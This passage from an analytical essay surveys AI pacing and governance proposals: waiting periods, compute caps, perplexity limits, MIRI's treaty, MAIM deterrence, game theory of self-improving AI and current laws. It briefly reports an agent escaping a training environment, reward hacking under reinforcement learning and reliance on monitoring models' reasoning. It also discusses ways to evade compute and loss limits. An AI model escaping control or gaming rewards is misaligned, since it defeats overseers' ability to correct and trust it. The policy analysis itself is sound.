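The company can also use the new model for safety research while it waits, so safety researchers would have better tools than capabilities researchers during that time. Outside evaluators would get some time too, though perhaps not enough. METR's review of the models Anthropic had in July took sixteen weeks to appear, and 90 days is only about thirteen weeks.

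A company could evade the rule by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" better than the last. It could also describe capabilities research as safety research, which would often be hard to disprove because a method that makes a model more reliable usually also makes it more useful. Or it could run the new model on chips that no inspector knows about. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that hidden chips would defeat almost any limit on the inputs to AI research, including limits that don't mention chips.

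### Caps on computing power for research

A more direct method is to limit how much of its computing power a company may spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15%. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on research that doesn't improve capabilities, such as safety work. With a cap of about 20%, the company could spend 51% on customers and 11% on the other research. This would slow the growth of capabilities and almost triple the computing power for research such as safety work.

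To show that it was complying, the company would log every job on its chips, classify each one and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used. If a tenth of that computing power were really going to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

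Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. Executives could lie, but the figures could also be wrong without deliberate deception. A company might move work to chips it doesn't count, or gradually stretch its definition of safety research. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported being at the 15% cap might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

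A percentage cap also allows more research as companies buy more chips. If a company tripled its stock of chips in a year, 15% of the new stock would equal 45% of the old stock. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research at the same level.

Legislators are already considering rules of this kind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe a bill introduced in California in December 2026 that combines a cap with a waiting period, both starting in April 2027. It would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and trained at least one very large model. During the waiting period they could test a new model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. (Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors.)

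### Limits on capability

Governments or companies could limit the capabilities of AI systems rather than the resources used in research. A laboratory would have to stop at a stated level of capability until it could make an adequate safety case for going further. This makes sense in principle, since a laboratory that solved its safety problems quickly could soon continue.

Someone has to decide whether a safety case is good enough, and Anthropic's own risk report shows how weak these cases still are. A company under commercial pressure would tend to find its own case convincing. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training, internal use or release if a model poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that this would be better than trusting the companies. But he expects disputes over judgement calls, given the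 current state of risk assessment, and finds caps on computing power more promising.

OpenAI hopes that a number can replace some of this judgement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability for what each one will be. If it gave the n tokens that actually appeared the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its loss is

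L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. This corresponds to a loss of about 0.69.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current ways of checking alignment to keep getting less reliable. Developers would therefore agree not to pass a set limit until they had, for example, a replacement for today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. At the rate that Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 into this range in about half a year.

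In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

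Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a worse score on a capability index. Developers could also change the measured loss by adjusting their training or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

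The last objection is the most serious because it means a limit could make things worse. Models may learn to cheat if training rewards them for results, so companies that could improve their models only through reinforcement learning would do more of the training that probably causes reward hacking.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and companies facing a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict.

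Even honestly reported numbers would be hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. The same uncertainty spread over more tokens gives a lower loss per token, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of secret text could correct for this, but companies currently test on their own code.

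A dishonest company could make a model look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that an extremely capable model could surely do without the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains Z, and a company trains its model to treat these tokens as almost impossible, so that each adds 100 to the total loss. The average loss would rise by 0.1, and a model at 0.65 would look like one at 0.75. An auditor would probably catch this trick, but there are subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They would use it alongside other measures.

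### Delays and pauses by single companies

Companies have also begun to slow down on their own. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an agent escaped from a training environment. According to Constantin, the company said this came "at a real competitive cost". This shows that a laboratory can stop its most important work at short notice, although the pause lasted only eleven days and followed a failure.

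Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without any such incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

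A six-week pause in pretraining matters less if the rest of the company keeps working. Anthropic's researchers can still look for better algorithms, and the delayed run will benefit from whatever they find. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to use its chips for later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might also be able to check whether the pause was real.

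### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland works with, has estimated these delays with a model of how AI could automate its own development. Gould and Bostock separately ran the latest version of the model. The table shows their results and Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a cap on computing power.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
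|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
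| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians from very wide distributions, so the real delay could easily be much shorter or longer. For the 60- to 90-day waiting period, he assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The delay would be shorter if the rule started later or companies could exempt small improvements. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm his, since they used the same group's model, and any mistake in how that model represents research would affect both.

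The waiting period delays later milestones more than earlier ones. It adds about two months before AI can fully automate AI research, and roughly another one and a half to three months before AI can do nearly all white-collar work. This is useful because an extra month with a model that resembles the dangerous ones is probably worth more to safety researchers than an extra month now.

But none of Amodei's specific measures would gain close to the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock make this point about his waiting period, and it holds whether or not a year or two would be enough. An agency could extend the waiting period, but anyone who accepts Amodei's estimate of the time needed has reason to want a stricter policy than the one he has proposed so far.

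### Whether to slow down or stop

Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable. He expects enormous benefits from AI, especially in medicine, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He also believes that people can make the risks "very small" by building AI carefully, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this claim about the risks more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that care and good management solve most problems with today's systems, but says this doesn't show that they would be enough for superintelligence.

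Lifland and his colleagues don't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping. They think many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, they would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

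Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants Anthropic to stop now, whatever its rivals do. He compares the company to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks a 14-day waiting period is like slowing to 85. He calculates that if Claude needed six more generations to escape human control, the waits would add only 84 days. Even that assumes research stops during the waits, and the table's figures for 14 days are lower because they assume it continues.

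Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid doing so. This is hard to dispute if Anthropic's stopping would delay the outcome. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, makes the opposing argument that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology but a 60% chance when a rival does.

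That calculation assumes that Anthropic will be the company that builds it. Suppose that stopping might persuade everyone else to slow down, and that a slowdown would give a 95% chance of a good outcome. If Anthropic is certain to win the race by staying in, stopping improves the odds only when the chance of persuading the others is above 57%. If Anthropic has just a one-in-three chance of winning, staying in gives about a 67% chance of a good outcome, and stopping is better when the chance of persuading the others is above 19%. These numbers are all guesses, but the case for staying in depends on Anthropic being both safer than its rivals and likely to beat them, and executives are apt to overestimate both.

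### The fear of losing the lead

A slowdown could also give the lead to people who care less about safety. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. During a halt, rivals could catch up and companies could keep buying chips, so progress might restart with a sudden jump. He finds adjusting the speed of progress more promising, but complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice. This lets supporters promise benefits that wouldn't appear and opponents attack policies that nobody wants.

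Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how many researchers a country has. If American companies could use at most 15% of their computing power for capabilities research while Chinese companies used 64% of theirs, American companies would still have about twice as much for this research (1.35 units against 0.64, taking China's total as 1 unit and America's as 9).

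Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not. If four American companies split the 1.35 units equally and shared nothing, each would have 0.34, about half of China's combined total. The American lead might survive a cap only if the companies could cooperate or the cap were looser. The lead would also shrink if export controls failed and China could buy many more advanced chips.

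Lifland and colleagues add that a slowdown in America would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Those companies train models partly on the outputs of American ones, and may steal algorithms or whole models. The slowdown helps most while China is behind, because China needs to copy less as it catches up. It could then overtake American companies that were still going slowly.

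These arguments make a slowdown of several months, or perhaps a year, look acceptable. They give much less support to a slowdown of many years, which Lifland and colleagues think is needed. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a longer slowdown would probably require China to slow down as well.

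## Enforcing it: making rivals comply

China would be much more likely to slow down if it expected the United States to do the same, but each government would have reasons to cheat. Conitzer uses game theory to work out how strong those reasons are. In his game, two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI.

### When it pays to start

A player who starts RSI gets a benefit of 1, and RSI does expected damage of r to each player, whoever starts it. Conitzer considers two extremes. In one, the risks from two processes add up. In the other, RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, so two processes are no more dangerous than one. The table gives your payoffs, and your rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

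| | Risks add up | Example: r = 3/4 | One process is as dangerous as two | Example: r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r | −1/2 | 1 − r | −1/2 |
| Only you start | 1 − r | 1/4 | 1 − r | −1/2 |
| Only your rival starts | −r | −3/4 | −r | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When risks add up, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the rival does. If r is below 1/2, both players start and gain. If r is between 1/2 and 1, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by starting but both end up worse off than if neither had started. If r is above 1, starting hurts even the player who does it, so neither should start.

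In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold back means little without enforcement, because either side gains by breaking it. When r is 3/4, a side that cheats gains 1/4, so the expected penalty has to be larger than that to deter cheating. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the penalty itself has to exceed 2.5, which is two and a half times the full value of RSI. Better inspections are probably easier to arrange than penalties that large.

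When r is above 1, the players need information more than threats. A government that understood the danger would hold back voluntarily, but one that mistakenly put r at 1/4 would go ahead. Conitzer says most people at the FAR.AI event would put r well above 3/2. People building self-improving AI presumably put it lower, so part of what looks like a conflict of interests may be a disagreement about facts.

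The game changes if one process is as dangerous as two. With r at 3/2, you do better to hold back if your rival does, since starting would leave you 1/2 worse off. But if your rival starts, you face the full danger anyway and might as well start too and get the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stick to the plan. It has two stable outcomes, and the one in which both hold back is better for everyone.

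Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. A tenant living there alone would never light one, but if the neighbour is already burning candles, going without won't save the house. He thinks they could have got into this absurd situation gradually, by lighting small candles for years until the shop had only very large ones. AI companies are also used to everyone pushing ahead, and may carry on out of habit now that the next step is RSI.

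Each tenant needs assurance that the other will hold back, not a threat of punishment. Let q be the chance that your rival starts. Starting gives you 1 − r whether or not your rival starts, while holding back gives you −qr on average, so you should hold back if q is below 1 − 1/r. The more dangerous both sides believe RSI to be, the less they need to trust each other. When r is 3/2, you need to think your rival at least two-thirds likely to hold back, but when r is 10, a 10% chance is enough.

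Conitzer suspects the truth lies between his two extremes. If a second process adds half as much danger as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1 and a Stag Hunt for r between 1 and 2, and above 2 neither player should start. Nobody knows r, so an enforcement scheme would need both penalties and reassurance.

He also assumes that a rival's RSI affects you only through the risk. A government that fears domination might instead count a rival's success as a loss of 1. Its best choice would stay the same, but when risks add up, both sides would lose from a race however small r was, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma for every r between 0 and 1. This version is probably closest to how Washington and Beijing see each other.

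The game treats starting RSI as a single deliberate act, though a laboratory could drift into it. Conitzer points out that governments could make starting it a clear decision by defining a red line. They would then need a way to tell whether a rival had crossed it.

### What inspectors can count

Inspectors can monitor the hardware used to train AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The chips sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off heat. A government can track chips from the factory, use satellites to look for data centres, and compare a site's power use with its stated purpose.

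Algorithms are much harder to find. A better training method might fit in a short file or in one researcher's memory, and a small experiment looks like any other job in a commercial data centre. Anthropic says AI's inputs are general-purpose, and believes that even detecting a violation, a lower standard than verifying compliance, would be much harder than for other technologies.

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that verification is possible in principle. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate an entire class of missiles, so any that inspectors found after the deadline was a violation. Inspectors would learn much less from finding 10,000 AI chips, because the same chips could be used to answer customers' questions, test a safety method or train a successor model. They would need to know how the chips were being used, but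 the owners have commercial and military secrets to protect.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI propose halting the most dangerous AI development, which they think might have to last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and bring in as many other countries as possible. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

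The agreement limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and anything larger is illegal. The limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

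No one would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. But 1,000 hidden chips could reach the upper threshold in a month. They would cost about $31 million and use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes, so the site would not necessarily stand out in satellite images.

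Governments would therefore have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues expect them to combine sales records, intelligence, data on power use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, because each superpower would assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the machines. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether somebody was training a new model or only running an existing one.

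The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computing power alone would fail as algorithms improved. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview those people and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could check that every authorised training run used methods from an approved list.

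AI that does research weakens this part of the plan, because a government can interview ten thousand scientists but a laboratory with capable models needs very few of them. Scher and colleagues concede that once somebody has trained a model that can substantially automate AI development, controls on training are no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to police how people use existing models. METR already thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, so the agreement might have to include these more invasive controls from the start.

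If a country refused to comply, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the country's AI project in other ways. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and America's lead, and that governments could abuse its powers. They reply that without it, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and controllable. People who doubt either will think the agreement is sure to reduce freedom, while the danger it is meant to prevent is speculative.

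The largest obstacle is that neither superpower wants such an agreement yet. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the risk, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. In Conitzer's terms, they think r is far above 1 and the leaders haven't realised it. If the leaders have heard the argument and still disagree, better verification won't persuade them to negotiate. The draft allows for this with a gradual version that starts with transparency and confidence-building.

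### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that won't sign an agreement might still threaten each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's AI project that aims at dominating the others before it succeeds. They would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres. The main red line is fully autonomous AI research (full RSI), which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion".

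Although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, MAIM threatens to stop a project in advance rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, because a state that let a rival build superintelligence might never be safe again. An agreed ladder of escalation would make such sabotage less likely to end in war.

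The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the state expects to lose by trying. Suppose the state would gain G from success, an attempt costs C, and sabotage defeats the attempt with probability d. The attempt is unattractive only if (1 − d)·G is less than C. If success is worth a hundred times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, make the similar objection that a state that stops its own programme loses the programme, which is roughly what it would lose to a successful saboteur.

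Sabotage probably isn't very reliable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, likely affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier copy of their model. In war games about superintelligence, the two superpowers often sabotage each other's projects, which slows both projects but doesn't stop them. To threaten enough damage to deter a rival, a state might have to target things unrelated to AI, which would carry a much higher risk of war.

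Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence needn't be perfect to be useful. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might also choose less provocative methods than full RSI. This is a good argument that threats would slow a race, but it doesn't answer MIRI's objection that they wouldn't end one.

The red line may also be impossible to see from outside. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a harder judgement with less evidence, then decide whether to risk a war over it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the designers of MAIM underestimate this difficulty. A laboratory could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to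 justify an attack.

MIRI adds that an intelligence recursion might go too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that red lines can be useful without being precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. But a laboratory could cross the line into full RSI without any visible sign, whereas a blackout would be obvious to everyone.

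Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A government could avoid this problem by demanding access to any large data centre, whatever its purpose, but it would then be threatening rivals that might have done nothing wrong.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz points out that for deterrence to work, everyone would have to believe that superintelligence was possible, that a rival would attack to prevent it, and that the attack would succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would do what was needed to stop it. Superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a bomb, so leaders would find it even easier to put off acting.

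*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that laboratories would also have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but not so secure that rival governments couldn't watch and sabotage them. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to secure its weights. Securing them protects the public from thieves, but a foreign government might see it as preparation for a breakout. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

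MIRI would keep deterrence but move the red line to something easier to see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Both this plan and the draft agreement assume that chips are a chokepoint, a scarce input through which governments can watch and limit AI development.

### How well computing power works as a chokepoint

Developers with far fewer chips are not far behind, which suggests that computing power is not a tight chokepoint. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Yet in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

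Three months may understate the gap. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, and leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers also learn from the outputs of American models, so part of their progress depends on computing power that American companies have already used. Even so, a government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability away from the public could count on months at most, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

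The chokepoint works better for RSI than for misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon may need only one copy of a model, which a few chips can run. Self-improvement at full speed takes many thousands of copies, plus computing power for their experiments. A defector (someone who secretly breaks a shared limit) might have 1,000 chips while a leading laboratory has a million. With the same model, the defector could do only about a thousandth as much research.

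Better algorithms would weaken this protection every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need less than 10²² in just over four years, and a developer could then train it without asking permission. After five years, the permitted group of 16 chips could train it in about a week, instead of the five years it would take today.

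At the slower estimated rate, a factor of 1.6 a year, the hundredfold fall would take almost ten years. If algorithmic progress started at the faster rate and AI doubled its speed, the fall would take about two years. Sudden jumps are also possible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but at some point they would have to monitor home computers.

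Developers can also split a training run between sites. Normally the chips must exchange data constantly, so developers keep them close together. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of chips train on their own for hundreds of steps before comparing results. A hundred groups of 16 chips could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, and each group would be small enough to escape monitoring under the draft agreement. At half that efficiency, the run would take little more than a month.

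Inspectors might still notice that somebody had bought 1,600 chips, because spreading them out doesn't reduce the number needed. The limit on each site is therefore useful only if governments also track who owns the chips. A training threshold also misses abilities a model gains by computing for longer when people use it, as reasoning models do.

All this suggests that limits on computing power could hold for some years if governments acted soon and also restricted research, but would be a poor permanent solution. Goertzel goes further and expects the chokepoint to disappear.

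### The vulnerable world and its price

If dangerous AI comes to need only ordinary computers, governments will have only people left to monitor. Nick Bostrom considers that situation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

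We were lucky that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and an electric current. Most people would never have used one, but a few would, and cities might not have survived. He hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless three conditions change: states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing something almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that require every country to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will always want to do harm.

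Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful AI to cause a catastrophe. If 1,000 people have access to it, the chance that at least one would is about 0.1%. If a million people have access, the chance is 63%. If everyone does, there are about 8,000 such people. Making them a little rarer wouldn't help much, so a government would have to stop nearly all of them beforehand.

Bostrom describes what this might require. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officials would intervene when it found something suspicious. He claims that something like this might be the only way to survive if we draw a black ball of this kind, though he doesn't present it as an attractive policy.

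Even a very accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would flag eight million people to catch 8,000. Like the surveillance that Forethought's permanent institution would need, it could also keep a tyranny in power for good.

This conclusion might not hold if AI helps defenders more than attackers, for example by finding software flaws before criminals do. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because at least one technology would probably favour attack, and even where defence eventually wins, attackers might have the advantage for a while. Governments could also restrict the technology while it is still difficult to build. MIRI's research ban is meant to do this, and would mean watching some tens of thousands of specialists instead of eight billion people. That would be much better, but it is only possible while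 AI research still needs specialists and large numbers of chips.

### The rules in place

The rules that exist today are far weaker than any of these proposals. Amodei compares Anthropic's embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but unlike those supervisors, they have no legal backing and depend on Anthropic's permission. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. This is the most useful existing measure for observing RSI, because much of RSI would happen before any model reached the public.

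On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed that by 31 December it will form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date.

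The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, makes the pledges sound stronger than they are. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model by Raschka's measure, has not signed.

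State laws do bind companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also covers catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, which is where RSI would begin. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reporting within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue.

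A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An annual audit might come too late if a laboratory were producing a new generation of AI every week.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is international but commits its signatories to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it in November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

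| Measure | Legally binding? | Effect on RSI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No | Lets outsiders observe it |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | No | Delays the use of new models for capabilities research |
| White House Accord | No | Sets no limit |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes | Require disclosure, and later audits in Illinois, but set no speed limit |
| Paris Call | No | Sets no limit |
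| California's proposed SB 27 | Only if it passes | Would cap research computing power and impose a waiting period |

None of the binding rules in the table yet limits how fast a company may let AI improve AI. Anthropic's waiting period does, and it could grow longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But the company could also abandon it. Amodei wants Congress to turn such limits into law, along with requirements for risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

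An American law would still leave China free to continue. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline through which the two governments could report AI incidents to each other. That could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't let either government check what the other was training.

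## Whether an open, decentralised network would be safer

Hotlines, waiting periods and limits on chips depend on a few known organisations controlling the most capable AI. Goertzel expects that control to end because he thinks AGI will run on ordinary computers. Governments could then no longer restrict access to it, and people would have to work out which kind of widely distributed AI they could survive. He favours a shared network that anyone can inspect, nobody owns and nobody would gain by stealing.

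He is trying to build one. Hyperon is an AI framework that he develops with colleagues at SingularityNET, which runs a marketplace for AI services. They plan to run it on ASI:Chain, a blockchain. (A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can rewrite it.)

### The seven hinges

Goertzel argues that the safest arrangement depends on seven features of the situation, which he calls hinges. He doesn't claim that decentralisation is automatically safe.

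| Hinge | Question | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon on ASI:Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does the first AGI need a giant computing centre, or can it run on scattered ordinary machines? | It runs on ordinary machines, so safety can't depend on watching data centres |
| Observability | Can people tell what the AI is doing, and whether it has rewritten itself or somebody has copied it? | People can read its reasoning steps |
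| Takeoff | Does self-improvement speed up gradually or leap ahead? | It improves through small changes that people can examine |
| Forkability | Can someone copy the AI and run it alone for their own ends? | A copy lacks the live network, which provides much of the intelligence |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of breakaway copies as it grows? | Every new participant helps it to improve faster |
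| Offence–defence balance | Does an early advantage in AI help attackers or defenders more? | Many participants look for attacks and share fixes |
| Stewardship | Do the people in charge want what is good for humanity, and are they competent? | Participants govern together, within constitutional limits |

The hinges form a decision path:

1. If AGI needs giant data centres, governments can choose whether to restrict it. If it runs anywhere, central control fails, and the only choice left is between distributed designs.
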